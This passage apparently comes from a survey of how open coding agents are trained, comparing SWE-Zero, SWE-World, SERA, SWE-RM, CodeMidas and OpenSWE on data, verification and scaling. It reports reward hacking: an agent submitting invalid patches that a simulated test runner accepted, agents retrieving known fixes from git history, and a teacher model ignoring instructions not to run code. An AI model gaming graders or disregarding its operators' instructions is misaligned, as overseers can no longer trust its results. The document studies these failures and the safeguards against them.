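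That makes it possible to collect trajectories from repositories that nobody has installed. Ludwig and colleagues pooled about 180,000 Python tasks from public collections, of which only 13,500 had a working container. In the first stage, SWE-Zero, an open-weight teacher attempted the tasks in the plain sandbox and was told not to run Python, tests or installers. It often did so anyway, and a program that checked its commands discarded 35% of the attempts. Further filters removed attempts that changed nothing, ran out of steps or edited the files that the hidden tests use. Filtering reduced more than a million attempts to 600,000, and the team kept two of these for each of 150,000 tasks.

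No test checked these 300,000 trajectories. The teacher solves 59.4% of SWE-bench Verified under the same restriction, so a large share of the trajectories probably end in a wrong patch.

The second stage, SWE-Hero, adds about 13,200 trajectories from real containers, where the teacher could run the code. But Ludwig and colleagues kept these trajectories whether or not they solved the task. The table shows, in percent, what each stage contributed to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

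| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Zero only | 57.5 | – |
| SWE-Hero only | 55.7 | 30.8 |
| Both stages | 62.2 | 44.1 |
| Both stages, but no running code during the benchmark | 57.7 | 42.2 |

The execution-free stage improved the final model by 6.5 points on Python tasks and 13.3 points on tasks in other languages, although all the stage's trajectories were in Python. Training on many more repositories probably made the model rely less on the conventions of a few projects.

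When it could not run code, the finished model scored almost the same on Verified as the model trained only on the first stage. The second stage seems mainly to have taught it to use the output of running programs. Ludwig and colleagues expect reading code without running it to fail on bugs such as race conditions, where the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

SWE-Zero reduces installation work but requires the teacher model to generate much more text. Its attempts contain about 40% fewer tokens than ordinary ones, so a million of them are equivalent in tokens to at least 600,000 ordinary attempts, compared with about 13,500 for the second stage. Adding more pull requests also brings diminishing returns. In a test with a 14-billion-parameter model, going from 4,000 pull requests to 150,000 raised the score from 42.1% to 49.1%, with the fastest gains before 32,000.

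OpenSWE's model of the same size did just as well without any such stage, using about as many trajectories from containers. Those trajectories had all passed their tests and came from a newer teacher model. Better selection and a better teacher may therefore help as much as training on 300,000 unchecked attempts.

### Predicting what the container would print

An agent can also work with command output predicted by a model. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song et al., 2026) leaves file operations to a real sandbox, since a model might invent files that don't exist. When the agent runs a program, a simulator predicts the program's output, any error message and the exit code. When the agent submits its patch, a second simulator acts as the test runner. It writes a report of which tests would pass and then gives a reward of 1 or 0.

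Both simulators are given the issue, the agent's changes so far, the code to be run and the gold patch, which is the only one of these the agent couldn't find for itself. The simulated test runner is also given the tests. Sun and colleagues trained the simulators on about 26,000 command outputs and 21,000 test results, recorded from agents working in real containers from SWE-Gym, SWE-rebench and R2E-Gym. The method therefore needs a stock of working environments to start with, but it can extend that stock to repositories that won't install.

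Predicted output is a poor replacement for real output when an agent depends on it. MiniMax-M2.1 solved 68.4% of SWE-bench Verified when its commands ran in Docker. It solved 60.2% with the best simulator, a 72-billion-parameter model, and 55.2% with a 32-billion-parameter version. These losses of 8 to 13 points are close to the 10 to 14 points that other models lost in Nvidia's experiment when they couldn't run anything. The comparison is rough because the models and scaffolds differ, but it suggests that simulated output helps a strong agent only a little.

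The better test simulator classified 77% of attempts correctly. About 22% of the patches it approved were wrong, and it rejected 19% of the correct patches. Judging a patch is especially error-prone because a single failing test fails the whole attempt.

These errors did little harm when the simulators supplied trajectories for imitation. Sun and colleagues trained the same model separately on 5,700 trajectories from simulated environments and 5,700 from Docker. It solved 52.2% of 500 tasks after training on the simulated trajectories and 51.4% after training on the Docker ones, a difference of four tasks.

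Reinforcement learning was more sensitive. With a test simulator that reasoned before giving its verdict, training raised the 32-billion-parameter agent from 52.0% to 55.0%. When the simulator gave its verdict immediately, the agent's attempts suddenly became much shorter after about 20 training steps, because it had learned to submit quick, invalid patches that the simulator accepted. This is reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without doing the task. In a separate comparison, adding the reasoning raised the simulator's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%.

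Sun and colleagues also report 68.2% when the simulator picks the best of eight attempts. The simulator's prompt includes the gold patch and the hidden tests, so this figure doesn't show what the agent could achieve on a new problem, where neither is available.

### SERA keeps the containers and drops the tests

In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI let the teacher run code but do not use tests to check its work. Tim Dettmers, a co-author, writes in a blog post that the team had 32 GPUs and lacked the resources for test infrastructure. They first accepted unchecked data to save money, then found that it worked.

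The method starts with correct code. The teacher model is given a prompt stating that one of 51 types of bug lies somewhere downstream of a randomly chosen function. Usually no one has put a bug there. The teacher explores the code anyway and finds something to change, such as a missing edge case, an inaccurate comment or clumsy code. It then describes its change as a pull request. In a new attempt, the teacher is given only that description and the original code, and tries to make the same change.

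"Soft verification" compares the two patches line by line:

r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

Here P₁ is the set of changed lines in the original patch, and P₂ is the set of changed lines in the later one. If the original changed ten lines and the later attempt reproduces six of them, r is 0.6, which passes a threshold of 0.5. The formula measures whether the teacher can repeat its own change, not whether the change was good, so a mistaken patch that is reproduced exactly scores 1.

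Even this check mattered little. Shen and colleagues trained models on up to 7,400 trajectories, with thresholds ranging from no required overlap to a complete match. The scores were similar, with no statistically significant difference (p = 0.066), though with three training runs per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a point or two. Shen and colleagues suggest that a student model can still learn from a wrong trajectory how to interpret a request, find the relevant code and turn an intention into an edit.

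SERA's data also compares well with test-checked data. Qwen3-32B scored 30.0% after training on 4,776 SERA trajectories that had passed the strictest line comparison, and 25.3% after training on the same number from SWE-smith. Both sets came from the same teacher model. The advantage may depend on the base model, because an older Qwen model had scored 32.6% after training on SWE-smith's data.

The released SERA-32B cost about $2,000 to make, including data generation and training. It solved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified with a context window of 32,000 tokens, the most text it could take in at once, and 54.2% with 64,000. Its base model, Qwen3-32B, solved 24.4% with the 32,000-token window.

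Shen and colleagues also project that matching Devstral Small 2, a strong open-weight model, would cost $9,000. Their appendices give other projections from $6,000 to $47,000, depending on the teacher model and whether they rent access to it or run it themselves. The target is Devstral's score of 50.0% with the smaller window. With a 64,000-token window, Devstral scores 59.1%, about five points above SERA-32B.

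None of these costs includes installing the repositories. SERA used 121 of the 128 that the SWE-smith team had already packaged in containers. SERA shows that a builder doesn't need tests, but its teacher model still had a command line and could write and run scripts to check its ideas.

### Adapting a model to private code

Shen and colleagues see companies' own software as the main application of their method. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model on a private codebase, whereas the owner of a proprietary model controls what goes into its training. A company could run an open-weight teacher on its own machines, generate trajectories from its own functions, and train a small model without sending code to a provider. The company wouldn't need a good test suite, which many internal projects presumably lack.

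They tried this on three public projects that appear in SWE-bench Verified, training a separate model for each on 8,000 trajectories at a cost of about $1,300. The table compares these specialised models with their teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, which is more than three times as large. Scores are the percentage of each project's tasks that the model solved.

| Project | Specialised, 32,000 tokens | Teacher, 32,000 tokens | Specialised, 64,000 tokens | Teacher, 64,000 tokens |
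|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 52.2 | 51.2 | 56.6 | 58.6 |
| Sympy | 51.1 | 48.9 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| Sphinx | 37.1 | 43.5 | 35.6 | 48.9 |

The specialised models roughly matched their teacher on two projects with the smaller window, but trailed it on all three with the larger one. Shen and colleagues attribute this shortfall to training the models only on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. They also rate the finding that a student can match its teacher as low-confidence, because the error margins overlap.

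Specialised data helped more than general data. On Django, a model trained on 10,000 general trajectories scored 45.6%, compared with 52.2% for the specialised model. On Sympy, the gap was only about two points.

Django, Sympy and Sphinx are also imperfect stand-ins for private software, because their code is public and both the teacher and the student were probably trained on it. On code that is new to both models, specialised training could help more, but the teacher might also produce worse examples. Dettmers acknowledges that a 32-billion-parameter model won't match the best models, and presents SERA as a strong small model for people who want to keep their code private.

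### Adding a model's opinion to the test result

Tests say only whether an attempt passed, so a model's judgement might add useful detail. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a model to read a whole trajectory with its patch and answer YES or NO to whether it solved the problem. The score is the probability of YES as a share of the two answers:

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

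The model was trained on about 100,000 trajectories that real tests had marked as successes or failures, so its training also depends on containers. Unlike the simulator in SWE-World, it isn't given the gold patch.

Like the verifiers in SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym, it can choose among several attempts. With 32 attempts per task, it raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% and the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. Given one successful and one failed attempt by Flash, it scores the successful one higher about 78% of the time. Its scores also match the actual success rates to within about five percentage points on average.

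A scoring model that is good at selecting the best of several attempts doesn't necessarily provide a good training reward. Shum and colleagues compared two scoring models that improved selection by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 points. Reinforcement learning was stable with one but collapsed with the other. The model that failed was worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones overall, and its calibration error was about three times as large. These errors can matter more in training because every score affects what the agent learns, while selection only requires the top-ranked attempt to be right.

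In their main experiment, Shum and colleagues add the score to the test result. An attempt that passes the tests earns 1 plus its score. A completed attempt that fails earns just its score, and an unfinished one earns its score minus 0.5. The model's score therefore can't rank a failed attempt above a successful one.

It can, however, rank eight failed attempts that would all earn zero from tests alone. Suppose one of them scores 0.5 and the other seven score 0.1. The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.132, so the higher-scoring attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. One real success and seven failures would give the same advantages, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. The agent therefore learns from a task that would otherwise have taught it nothing if the model's preference is right, but if the preference is wrong, training reinforces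 the wrong attempt as strongly as it would a real success.

On balance, the scores helped. Agents trained with both signals scored 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. Training with the scoring model alone produced faster progress at first but a weaker final result. On SWE-bench Multilingual, an agent trained with the scoring model alone did about as well as one trained with tests alone (33.0% against 33.3%), while one trained with a poorly calibrated scoring model scored only 21.0%.

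### Which stage of training needs running code?

There is fairly good evidence that imitation learning can work without test checks. SERA's thresholds made little difference, and SWE-Hero kept its failed trajectories. A student copies thousands of decisions in each trajectory, and a capable teacher makes many sensible ones even when its final patch is wrong. The set of examples is also fixed, which limits the damage because the student can't find more of the same mistakes to learn from.

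An error rate that did no visible harm in SWE-World's training examples can ruin a reinforcement learning run. If the judge model wrongly accepts a certain kind of patch, the agent earns more reward by producing it and soon produces it often. Real tests have faults too, but the results so far favour running them in containers for reinforcement learning, with a model's score as a supplement.

A group with limited resources could first train an agent on unchecked trajectories from many repositories, then use a smaller set from containers to teach it to run code and respond to errors. SWE-Hero used about 13,000 tasks for the second step, which is still more than five times the size of SWE-Gym. No experiment here establishes the minimum number needed.

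These savings also depend on a teacher model that can already repair software. Shum and colleagues list Qwen3-Coder and GLM-4.5 among the models that companies trained with feedback from tests, and SWE-Zero and SERA drew their trajectories from those model families. Models trained on these trajectories therefore get some of the benefit of environments that someone else built and ran. A developer whose model is already among the best has no such teacher to copy, and Shen and colleagues say reinforcement learning may be the only way to improve it further.

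Avoiding installation may also deprive an agent of useful practice. *DockSmith* (2026) describes a model trained to build Docker environments, which requires working out dependencies and recovering from failed commands. Adding this task to the model's training on repairs improved its results on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench, and helped it recover from errors when it ran code.

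## Does the number of environments matter more, or their quality?

By early 2026, anyone could download tens of thousands of executable tasks, most of which no person had checked. To check the tasks their pipeline had accepted, Badertdinov and colleagues sampled 300 from SWE-rebench V2, 60 in each of five languages (Python, JavaScript, Go, Rust and Scala). Seven models attempted each task three times. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, solving 25.2% in a single attempt. GLM-4.7 solved 21.3%, DeepSeek-V3.2 17.4% and GPT-5.2 17.0%.

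These scores are low for such strong models. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists results of 73.8% for GLM-4.7 and 73.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2 on SWE-bench Verified, but the same models scored 27.2% and 23.3% on the 60 Python tasks in the sample. The tasks may be harder, and the scaffolds differ, but some of the tasks may also be impossible to solve as written. Claude passed 65 of its 66 attempts at the 22 Python tasks it solved at least once, and failed all 114 attempts at the other 38. A strong model often fails a hard task on one attempt and solves it on the next, so difficulty alone would probably have produced more mixed results. Results were more mixed in the other four languages.

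### Faults that mislead training

Badertdinov and colleagues read the failed attempts and found three recurring problems. The clearest is a test that requires a name that doesn't appear in the issue, like the `to_bool` function in SWE-Factory's example from attrs. SWE-rebench V2 partly addresses this by having a model list the functions and classes that each task's tests call, with their inputs and outputs. Users can add this list to the problem text.

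Other issues depend on outside pages. A report may say only that a function should follow a linked specification. The agent may have no internet access, and the page may have changed or require a login.

In some tasks, an agent fixed the reported bug but broke a test in a seemingly unrelated part of the program. Badertdinov and colleagues don't always count this as a flaw in the task, since the test may have caught real damage.

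They turned these findings into labels for the whole collection and added four more, for vague issues, unstated specialist knowledge, tests inside ordinary source files, and developers' patches with unrelated changes that the tests require. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b assigned the labels. It solved 8.8% of the tasks, the lowest share of the seven models, but it could see the developers' patch and tests when labelling. The labels are useful for choosing a subset of tasks, but their effect on a trained agent is unknown because Badertdinov and colleagues didn't train agents with and without the labelled tasks. They also don't report how common each fault was among the 300 tasks.

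Tests can also accept a wrong repair, as in the OpenSWE task where comparing part of a commit hash is enough to pass. Fu and colleagues class this task as unsolvable because passing its tests is not the same as resolving its issue. In their example of an issue that gives the answer away, the reward is correct, but the trajectory contains almost no searching or diagnosis for a student model to learn from.

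When a test requires a name the task never states, the harm depends on the training method. In imitation learning, the test mostly wastes money, because good trajectories are thrown away. In reinforcement learning, it can train the model away from correct solutions. Suppose an agent attempts the attrs task eight times and writes a correct function every time, but calls it `to_bool` in only two of them. GRPO gives those two attempts an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58, so training makes six correct solutions less likely because of their names.

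### When the answer is within reach

Most mined tasks come from changes that developers merged long ago, so the solution already exists in later versions of the project. Sometimes the repository history in the container also includes a copy. An agent that finds the solution can pass the tests without diagnosing the problem. This is a form of reward hacking, and training on such attempts teaches the model to look for answers instead of working them out.

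Fu and colleagues dealt with this after collecting their trajectories, by discarding every one in which the agent ran `git pull`, which fetches newer code. Song and colleagues blocked commands while the agent was working. When it tried `git log` or `git show`, which display a project's history, the environment returned a message to use something else. They applied this rule during both the teachers' attempts and reinforcement learning.

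Discarding trajectories that used the shortcut can be enough for imitation learning, because the student trains only on the remaining examples. In reinforcement learning, the shortcut has to be unavailable or unrewarded from the start, because a model that gains from it once will try it more often. Both safeguards rely on a list of commands, so they work only if the builders have thought of every route to the answer. Deleting the later history from the container, as in Maco-RL, is more reliable. CodeMidas's search for leftover answers can also catch routes the builders did not anticipate.

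A reward can also be wrong because of how an attempt ends. Early in Song and colleagues' reinforcement learning, about 20% of attempts ran out of turns, tokens or time, often because the model kept writing and rerunning tests without submitting anything. All of these attempts received zero reward, but when the researchers graded them, 24.3% had already solved the task. The average reward fell and training eventually collapsed. Song and colleagues then had the system submit whatever the agent had written when time ran out, and gave successful solutions half the normal reward. They also excluded attempts whose container had failed to start, since the model hadn't caused those failures. After these changes, training was stable.

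### Choosing tasks by difficulty

A task without faults can still be useless to a particular model, because reinforcement learning gets no signal from a task that the model always solves or always fails. Many builders also select tasks by difficulty for imitation learning. Fu and colleagues had GLM-4.7 attempt each OpenSWE task four times and kept the successful trajectories only if it had solved the task once or twice. If the model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance that the task survives this filter is

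P(keep) = 4p(1 − p)³ + 6p²(1 − p)²

The first term covers exactly one success and the second exactly two. The chance of one or the other is 63% for a task the model solves 25% of the time, 19% for a task it solves 5% of the time, and 1% for a task it solves 95% of the time, so the rule favours hard tasks over easy ones.

The filter also removes some faulty tasks without identifying the fault. A task whose issue gives away the answer will usually produce four successes, and an impossible task will produce none. But if the tests require a name that the issue doesn't state, and GLM-4.7 guesses it in one attempt out of four, the filter keeps the task as suitably difficult. Checking the success rate therefore can't replace checking the tests, and CodeMidas does both.

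Fu and colleagues write that selecting environments by difficulty made training significantly more efficient than using all of them, but none of their reported experiments tests this. They applied the same difficulty filter to OpenSWE and to SWE-rebench, the collection they compared it with, and trained no model on unfiltered tasks from either.

Song and colleagues ran the missing comparison on other collections. Two open-weight teachers, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, attempted each task three to 12 times. One student model learned from randomly chosen successful trajectories and solved 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Another learned only from tasks that the teachers sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and it solved 57.8%. The gain is 18 tasks out of 500, so it is probably real, but chance could account for part of it. Tasks that the teachers never solved gave neither student any successful trajectories,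 so the improvement must have come from leaving out the tasks that the teachers always solved.

Song and colleagues' records show how much the yield varies between collections. The last column gives the number of trajectories left after this filter and another that removed overlong or badly formatted attempts.

| Collection | Tasks | Solved at least once | Successful trajectories | Kept for training |
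|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 1,068 | 5,685 | 2,948 |
| SWE-rebench | 6,542 | 4,268 | 10,861 | 7,157 |
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 3,234 | 18,398 | 2,462 |
| SWE-smith | 14,103 | 6,353 | 17,901 | none |

R2E-Gym produced the most successful trajectories but lost 87% of them, largely because so many of its tasks were easy for the teachers. SWE-rebench started with fewer successes but lost only a third of them, so it contributed more to the final model.

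A less resource-intensive way to reduce the weight of easy tasks is to limit how many trajectories each task can contribute. Pan and colleagues tried this after sampling 30 attempts at each of SWE-Gym's 230 easier tasks. Keeping at most two successes per task worked slightly better than keeping them all, and training was faster. Yang and colleagues used a limit of three in SWE-smith for the same reason. They found no clear link between difficulty and the student's score, but they measured difficulty by having a model read and rate each task, and a teacher's actual success rate may be a better guide.

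Simple rules can help select better tasks even before any model attempts them. *SWE-Dev* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) filtered 88,000 issues down to 38,000 by dropping trivial or irrelevant ones and those with patches of unsuitable length. A model trained on attempts at the retained issues scored 15.4%, compared with 12.4% for one trained on attempts at the discarded issues. Neither set of attempts had been checked with tests.

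Wang and colleagues also measured the benefit of checking solutions with tests. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 15.9% when trained on 900 trajectories that had passed their tests, compared with 14.7% when trained on 900 random ones, averaged over three runs. In their experiments, picking better issues raised the score by three points, and checking the solutions raised it by about one. An effect that small is compatible with SERA's finding that checking had no significant benefit.

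### What the scaling curves measure

If environments are scarce, adding more should produce better agents. In most of the published curves that seem to show this, the horizontal axis is the number of trajectories or training steps. A builder can increase both without adding environments, by sampling the same tasks again or training longer on the same examples.

Among the early studies, Pan and colleagues came closest to separating these quantities. They collected 491 successful trajectories from 294 distinct tasks and trained models on a quarter, half and all of the trajectories. The 32-billion-parameter model was still improving when they used the full set. They then repeated the experiment with one trajectory per task, and again by adding whole repositories one at a time. At equal numbers of trajectories, the results were similar whether the additional trajectories came from new tasks or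 familiar ones, so they concluded that neither the number nor the variety of tasks was limiting the model's performance. Their result covers a few hundred tasks and may not hold for thousands.

The useful amount of data depends on the model's size. Jain and colleagues trained models on 100 to 3,200 trajectories from R2E-Gym. Their 14-billion-parameter model levelled off at about 800, while the 32-billion-parameter model was still improving at 3,200, though each increase in data helped less.

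Song and colleagues report a curve that rises from 6.2% without training to 57.8% after 60,000 samples and flattens beyond 48,000. The curve probably counts repeats, because their filters left only 12,567 distinct trajectories and they trained for five passes, which makes about 63,000 samples. If so, the flattening means that a fifth pass over the same trajectories added little, and new tasks might still have helped.

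OpenSWE's curve has the same problem. Fu and colleagues report log-linear growth, meaning that every doubling raises the score by about the same number of points. The fit is good for both model sizes and both scaffolds, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97. They see no sign of levelling off and conclude that more environments would bring further gains. But the horizontal axis shows training steps. With about 13,000 trajectories, five passes and 128 trajectories per step, training takes

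13,000 × 5 / 128 ≈ 508 steps

which is roughly where the curves end. A single pass takes about 100 steps, so the remaining four-fifths of training repeats trajectories that the model has already seen. Fu and colleagues mention building subsets of different sizes, but they present the results by step. The curve mostly shows that longer training helped, which would be true whether or not more environments would help.

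### A thousand checked tasks against eight thousand unchecked

Ye and colleagues varied both the number and the quality of tasks in one experiment. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of MiMo-V2.5 on 1,000, 3,000 or all 5,545 of the finished CodeMidas tasks. They trained another copy on about 8,000 tasks from an earlier stage of the pipeline, before it cleaned the environments, checked that the tests gave consistent results or filtered the tasks using agents' attempts. The table shows scores in percent on DeepSWE and on 200 CodeMidas tasks held out for validation.

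| Training tasks | DeepSWE | CodeMidas validation |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.0 | 35.0 |
| 1,000 checked | 17.6 | 41.3 |
| 3,000 checked | 19.1 | 43.2 |
| 5,545 checked | 21.7 | 44.7 |
| About 8,000 unchecked | 17.1 | 40.2 |

On these two tests, models trained on a thousand checked tasks did at least as well as models trained on eight times as many unchecked ones. Checking helped less elsewhere. On SWE-bench Pro, even the model trained on the full checked set scored only 0.6 points higher than the one trained on the unchecked set. Ye and colleagues also removed all the checks at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

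More tasks also seem to help, since each larger set of checked tasks did better. However, the training runs may have been too short to use all the tasks. Ye and colleagues report results for up to 70 steps, with a batch size of 32 and 32 attempts per task. If the batch size counts tasks, a whole run used 32 × 70 = 2,240 of them. The runs with 3,000 and 5,545 tasks would both have ended before using every task once, so it would be hard to attribute the difference between them to the larger set. The run with 1,000 tasks would have used them all after 31 steps. It had its best validation score at step 30 and then fell behind, when it would have been repeating tasks.

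On this reading, a larger collection helps until it has enough tasks for the whole training run, and after that quality matters more. This reading would also explain why the unchecked set did so poorly despite its size. The model would have trained on only about 2,240 of those tasks too, and many of them would have been broken, impossible or too easy to produce a useful update.

### OpenSWE against SWE-rebench

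Fu and colleagues also compared two whole collections, OpenSWE and the 18,800 SWE-rebench environments that worked on their machines, using the same teacher, filter and training procedure for both. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks resolved, averaged over two runs.

| Model and scaffold | Trained on SWE-rebench | Trained on OpenSWE | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, SWE-agent | 50.2 | 62.4 | 61.4 |
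| 72B, SWE-agent | 63.4 | 66.0 | 68.0 |
| 32B, OpenHands | 51.4 | 59.8 | 60.3 |
| 72B, OpenHands | 62.4 | 65.0 | 65.5 |

OpenSWE did better than SWE-rebench in every comparison, but its lead varied widely by model. With the SWE-agent scaffold, it led by 12.2 points for the 32-billion-parameter model and only 2.6 for the 72-billion-parameter one. Fu and colleagues attribute OpenSWE's advantage to the quality and diversity of its environments.

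The number of trajectories could also explain the difference. OpenSWE has more than twice as many environments as SWE-rebench. If the difficulty filter kept the same share of both, about 3,700 SWE-rebench environments remained, compared with 9,000 from OpenSWE. With five passes over each set, the models trained on SWE-rebench would also have had less than half as many training steps. The larger model may have needed fewer examples to learn the same skills, which would explain its smaller loss.

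The RepoFactory comparison supports this explanation. OpenSWE's advantage disappeared when each collection supplied about 11,000 trajectories from the same teacher. The model scored 68.8% on SWE-bench Verified after training on SWE-rebench and 64.6% after training on OpenSWE. It was already strong before this training, so the result may not carry over to Qwen2.5.

Combining the collections changed scores by −1.0 to +2.0 points compared with OpenSWE alone. Each score is an average of two runs, so most of the changes could be due to chance. At this scale, several thousand more public repair tasks seem to add little, at least for a student model trained only by imitation.

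### Were environments the limit?

The early groups complained of too few environments but didn't use most of their tasks to train their published models. Pan and colleagues trained on successes from 294 of SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks (12%), and attributed this to their limited sampling budget. Yang and colleagues had their teacher model attempt 8,686 of SWE-smith's tasks (17.3%).

Song and colleagues' work is a better test because they built no new environments. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, SWE-Gym's base model, on tasks from SWE-Gym, SWE-rebench and R2E-Gym, all available by mid-2025. It scored 57.8% after imitation learning and 61.4% after reinforcement learning, while SWE-Gym's own model scored 20.6%. OpenSWE spent $891,000 building environments, and its best 32-billion-parameter model scored only one point higher than Song's, at 62.4%, though that model started from a version of Qwen2.5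 without the extra training on code.

The table below lists the main published agents based on 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. All scores are for a single attempt at each SWE-bench Verified task.

| Agent | Score (%) | Teacher | Trajectories | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym (2024) | 20.6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | 491 | OpenHands |
| R2E-Gym (2025) | 34.4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3,321 | R2E-Gym |
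| SWE-smith (2025) | 40.2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5,016 | SWE-agent |
| SWE-Dev (2025) | 36.6 | DeepSeek-V3 | – | OpenHands |
| SWE-Master (2026) | 57.8 | MiniMax-M2, GLM-4.6 | 12,567 | R2E-Gym |
| SWE-Master with RL (2026) | 61.4 | MiniMax-M2, GLM-4.6 | 12,567, plus its own attempts | R2E-Gym |
| OpenSWE (2026) | 62.4 | GLM-4.7 | about 13,000 | SWE-agent |

The score tripled in about fifteen months on the same generation of base model, but the environments were only one of several things that changed. The teachers became much stronger, and the number of trajectories grew 26-fold. Agents could also take more steps per task. SWE-Gym's model averaged 32, whereas SWE-Master's took 94 before reinforcement learning, and OpenSWE allowed up to 300. Filtering became stricter, and the scaffolds differed between projects.

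Researchers have measured a few of these changes separately. Jain and colleagues found that including the teacher's written reasoning in the training examples raised the score from 30.4% to 34.4%. Wang and colleagues gained 2.6 points by allowing 75 turns per task instead of 30. Song and colleagues' difficulty filter added 3.6 points, and their reinforcement learning added another 3.6. Switching from OpenHands to SWE-agent raised the score of OpenSWE's model by 2.6 points. These experiments used different models and data, so the gains can't simply be added up, but each is small compared with the total rise of 41.8 points. Much of the rest probably came from better teachers, more trajectories and more environments, which all changed at the same time.

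Fu and colleagues trained their 72-billion-parameter model only on software tasks, but its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 60.4% to 72.6%. They suggest that debugging teaches planning and logical decomposition. The model may also have learned to reason more carefully by reproducing the thoughts of its teacher, GLM-4.7, in thousands of trajectories.

More environments did make some of this progress possible. OpenSWE's trajectories came from about 9,000 tasks, more than SWE-Gym could have supplied even if its teacher models had solved every task. A strict difficulty filter also requires a large starting collection, and OpenSWE's filter discarded four out of five environments. But SWE-Gym's small collection could support a much stronger model than the first one trained on it, since Scale-SWE later reached 54.8% with the same tasks.

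## Why did open agents learn from proprietary models, and do they still need to?

In 2024, Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on SWE-Gym's tasks with two proprietary models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as teachers. They needed teachers to write repairs because tests can only check them. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved only 7.0% of SWE-bench Verified before training, so it had few successes of its own to learn from. In 2026, Scale-SWE trained a model on the same tasks with an open-weight teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2.

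### Why early projects paid for successes

A model that rarely succeeds needs many attempts to produce enough good training examples. Yang and colleagues got 6,457 successful trajectories from 17,906 attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model that succeeded 7% of the time would have needed about 92,000 attempts to produce as many. Its successes would also have come mostly from the easiest tasks, so training it on them would mainly have taught it to repeat what it could already do. Claude's successes included repairs that the student model couldn't make.

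Even the best models of the time left many tasks unsolved. For R2E-Gym, Jain and colleagues collected 3,321 successful trajectories from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering only 2,048 of its 4,578 tasks.

Factors other than the choice of teacher also mattered. Yang and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 500 successful trajectories from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which had also taught SWE-Gym's agent. Their model solved 28.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.6% for SWE-Gym's agent, which had learned from 491 trajectories. The two projects used different tasks and scaffolds, and either could explain the gap. When Yang and colleagues used ten times as many trajectories, from the stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose to 40.2%.

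Proprietary teachers also had practical drawbacks. Shen and colleagues put the cost of a SWE-smith trajectory at about 52 cents, which made it expensive to repeat an experiment often enough to separate real effects from chance. They add that providers often hide a model's full reasoning. This is a drawback because Jain and colleagues had found that a student learns more when its examples include the teacher's thoughts. A provider can also change the model behind its interface, so another group may be unable to reproduce earlier results.

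### SWE-Gym's attempts at self-improvement

Pan and colleagues also used two scaffolds to test whether a model could learn from its own successful attempts. They measured the results on SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 mostly easier tasks.

The first scaffold, OpenHands, leaves the planning to the model. A 32-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on the 491 teacher trajectories attempted every SWE-Gym task six times. About 6% of the attempts succeeded, which gave 868 new trajectories. Pan and colleagues then fine-tuned the original model, before any fine-tuning, on the old and new trajectories together. It solved 8.7% of SWE-bench Lite (26 tasks), compared with 15.3% (46 tasks) for the model trained on the teachers' trajectories alone.

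They suggest that a more advanced training algorithm or a stronger base model might have worked. The mix of examples probably also contributed to the failure. Nearly two-thirds now came from a weak model, which still repeated the same action three times in a row on 18% of the Lite tasks. The test filter doesn't remove such steps from attempts that passed.

The second scaffold, Moatless Tools, takes the model through a fixed workflow, so the model has less to plan. The untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved 19.0% of SWE-bench Lite this way. In OpenHands, it solved 3.0% before training and 15.3% after learning from Claude and GPT-4o. For early models, a restrictive scaffold could help as much as learning from proprietary models.

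In each round of training, each model trained on its own successful attempts at SWE-Gym's 230 easier tasks. After two rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 7.0% to 10.0%. The larger model's score rose from 19.0% to 19.7%, a gain of two tasks, all in the first round.

Much of what the models learned was to submit some change to the code. The smaller model left the code unedited on 56.3% of tasks before training and 23.3% after, so it edited the code on about 99 more tasks, but it solved only nine more. The larger model submitted about 44 fewer empty patches and solved two more tasks. Pan and colleagues attribute its small gain to the scaffold's limited range of actions and to rejection sampling, which can help a model succeed more often on tasks it already sometimes solves but doesn't show it how to solve tasks it always fails.

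### Reinforcement learning without a teacher

Reinforcement learning can use failures as well, but it still needs some successes to compare them with. Suppose a model solves every task with the same probability p. The chance that eight attempts at a task give mixed results is

P(mixed) = 1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸

A model that succeeds on 3% of its attempts has a 22% chance of solving a task at least once in eight independent attempts. The chance is 44% for a model that succeeds 7% of the time and 88% for one that succeeds 23% of the time. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which lowers all three chances, but a stronger starting model still gets useful feedback from many more tasks.

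Qwen3-32B, released in 2025, solved about 23% of SWE-bench Verified before any training on repairs. That made it a good candidate for learning without a teacher, and Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes the best-known early attempt. Together AI, a cloud-computing company, and the research group Agentica trained the model with reinforcement learning alone. (A later benchmark, on which CodeMidas's builders measured their model, is also called DeepSWE.)

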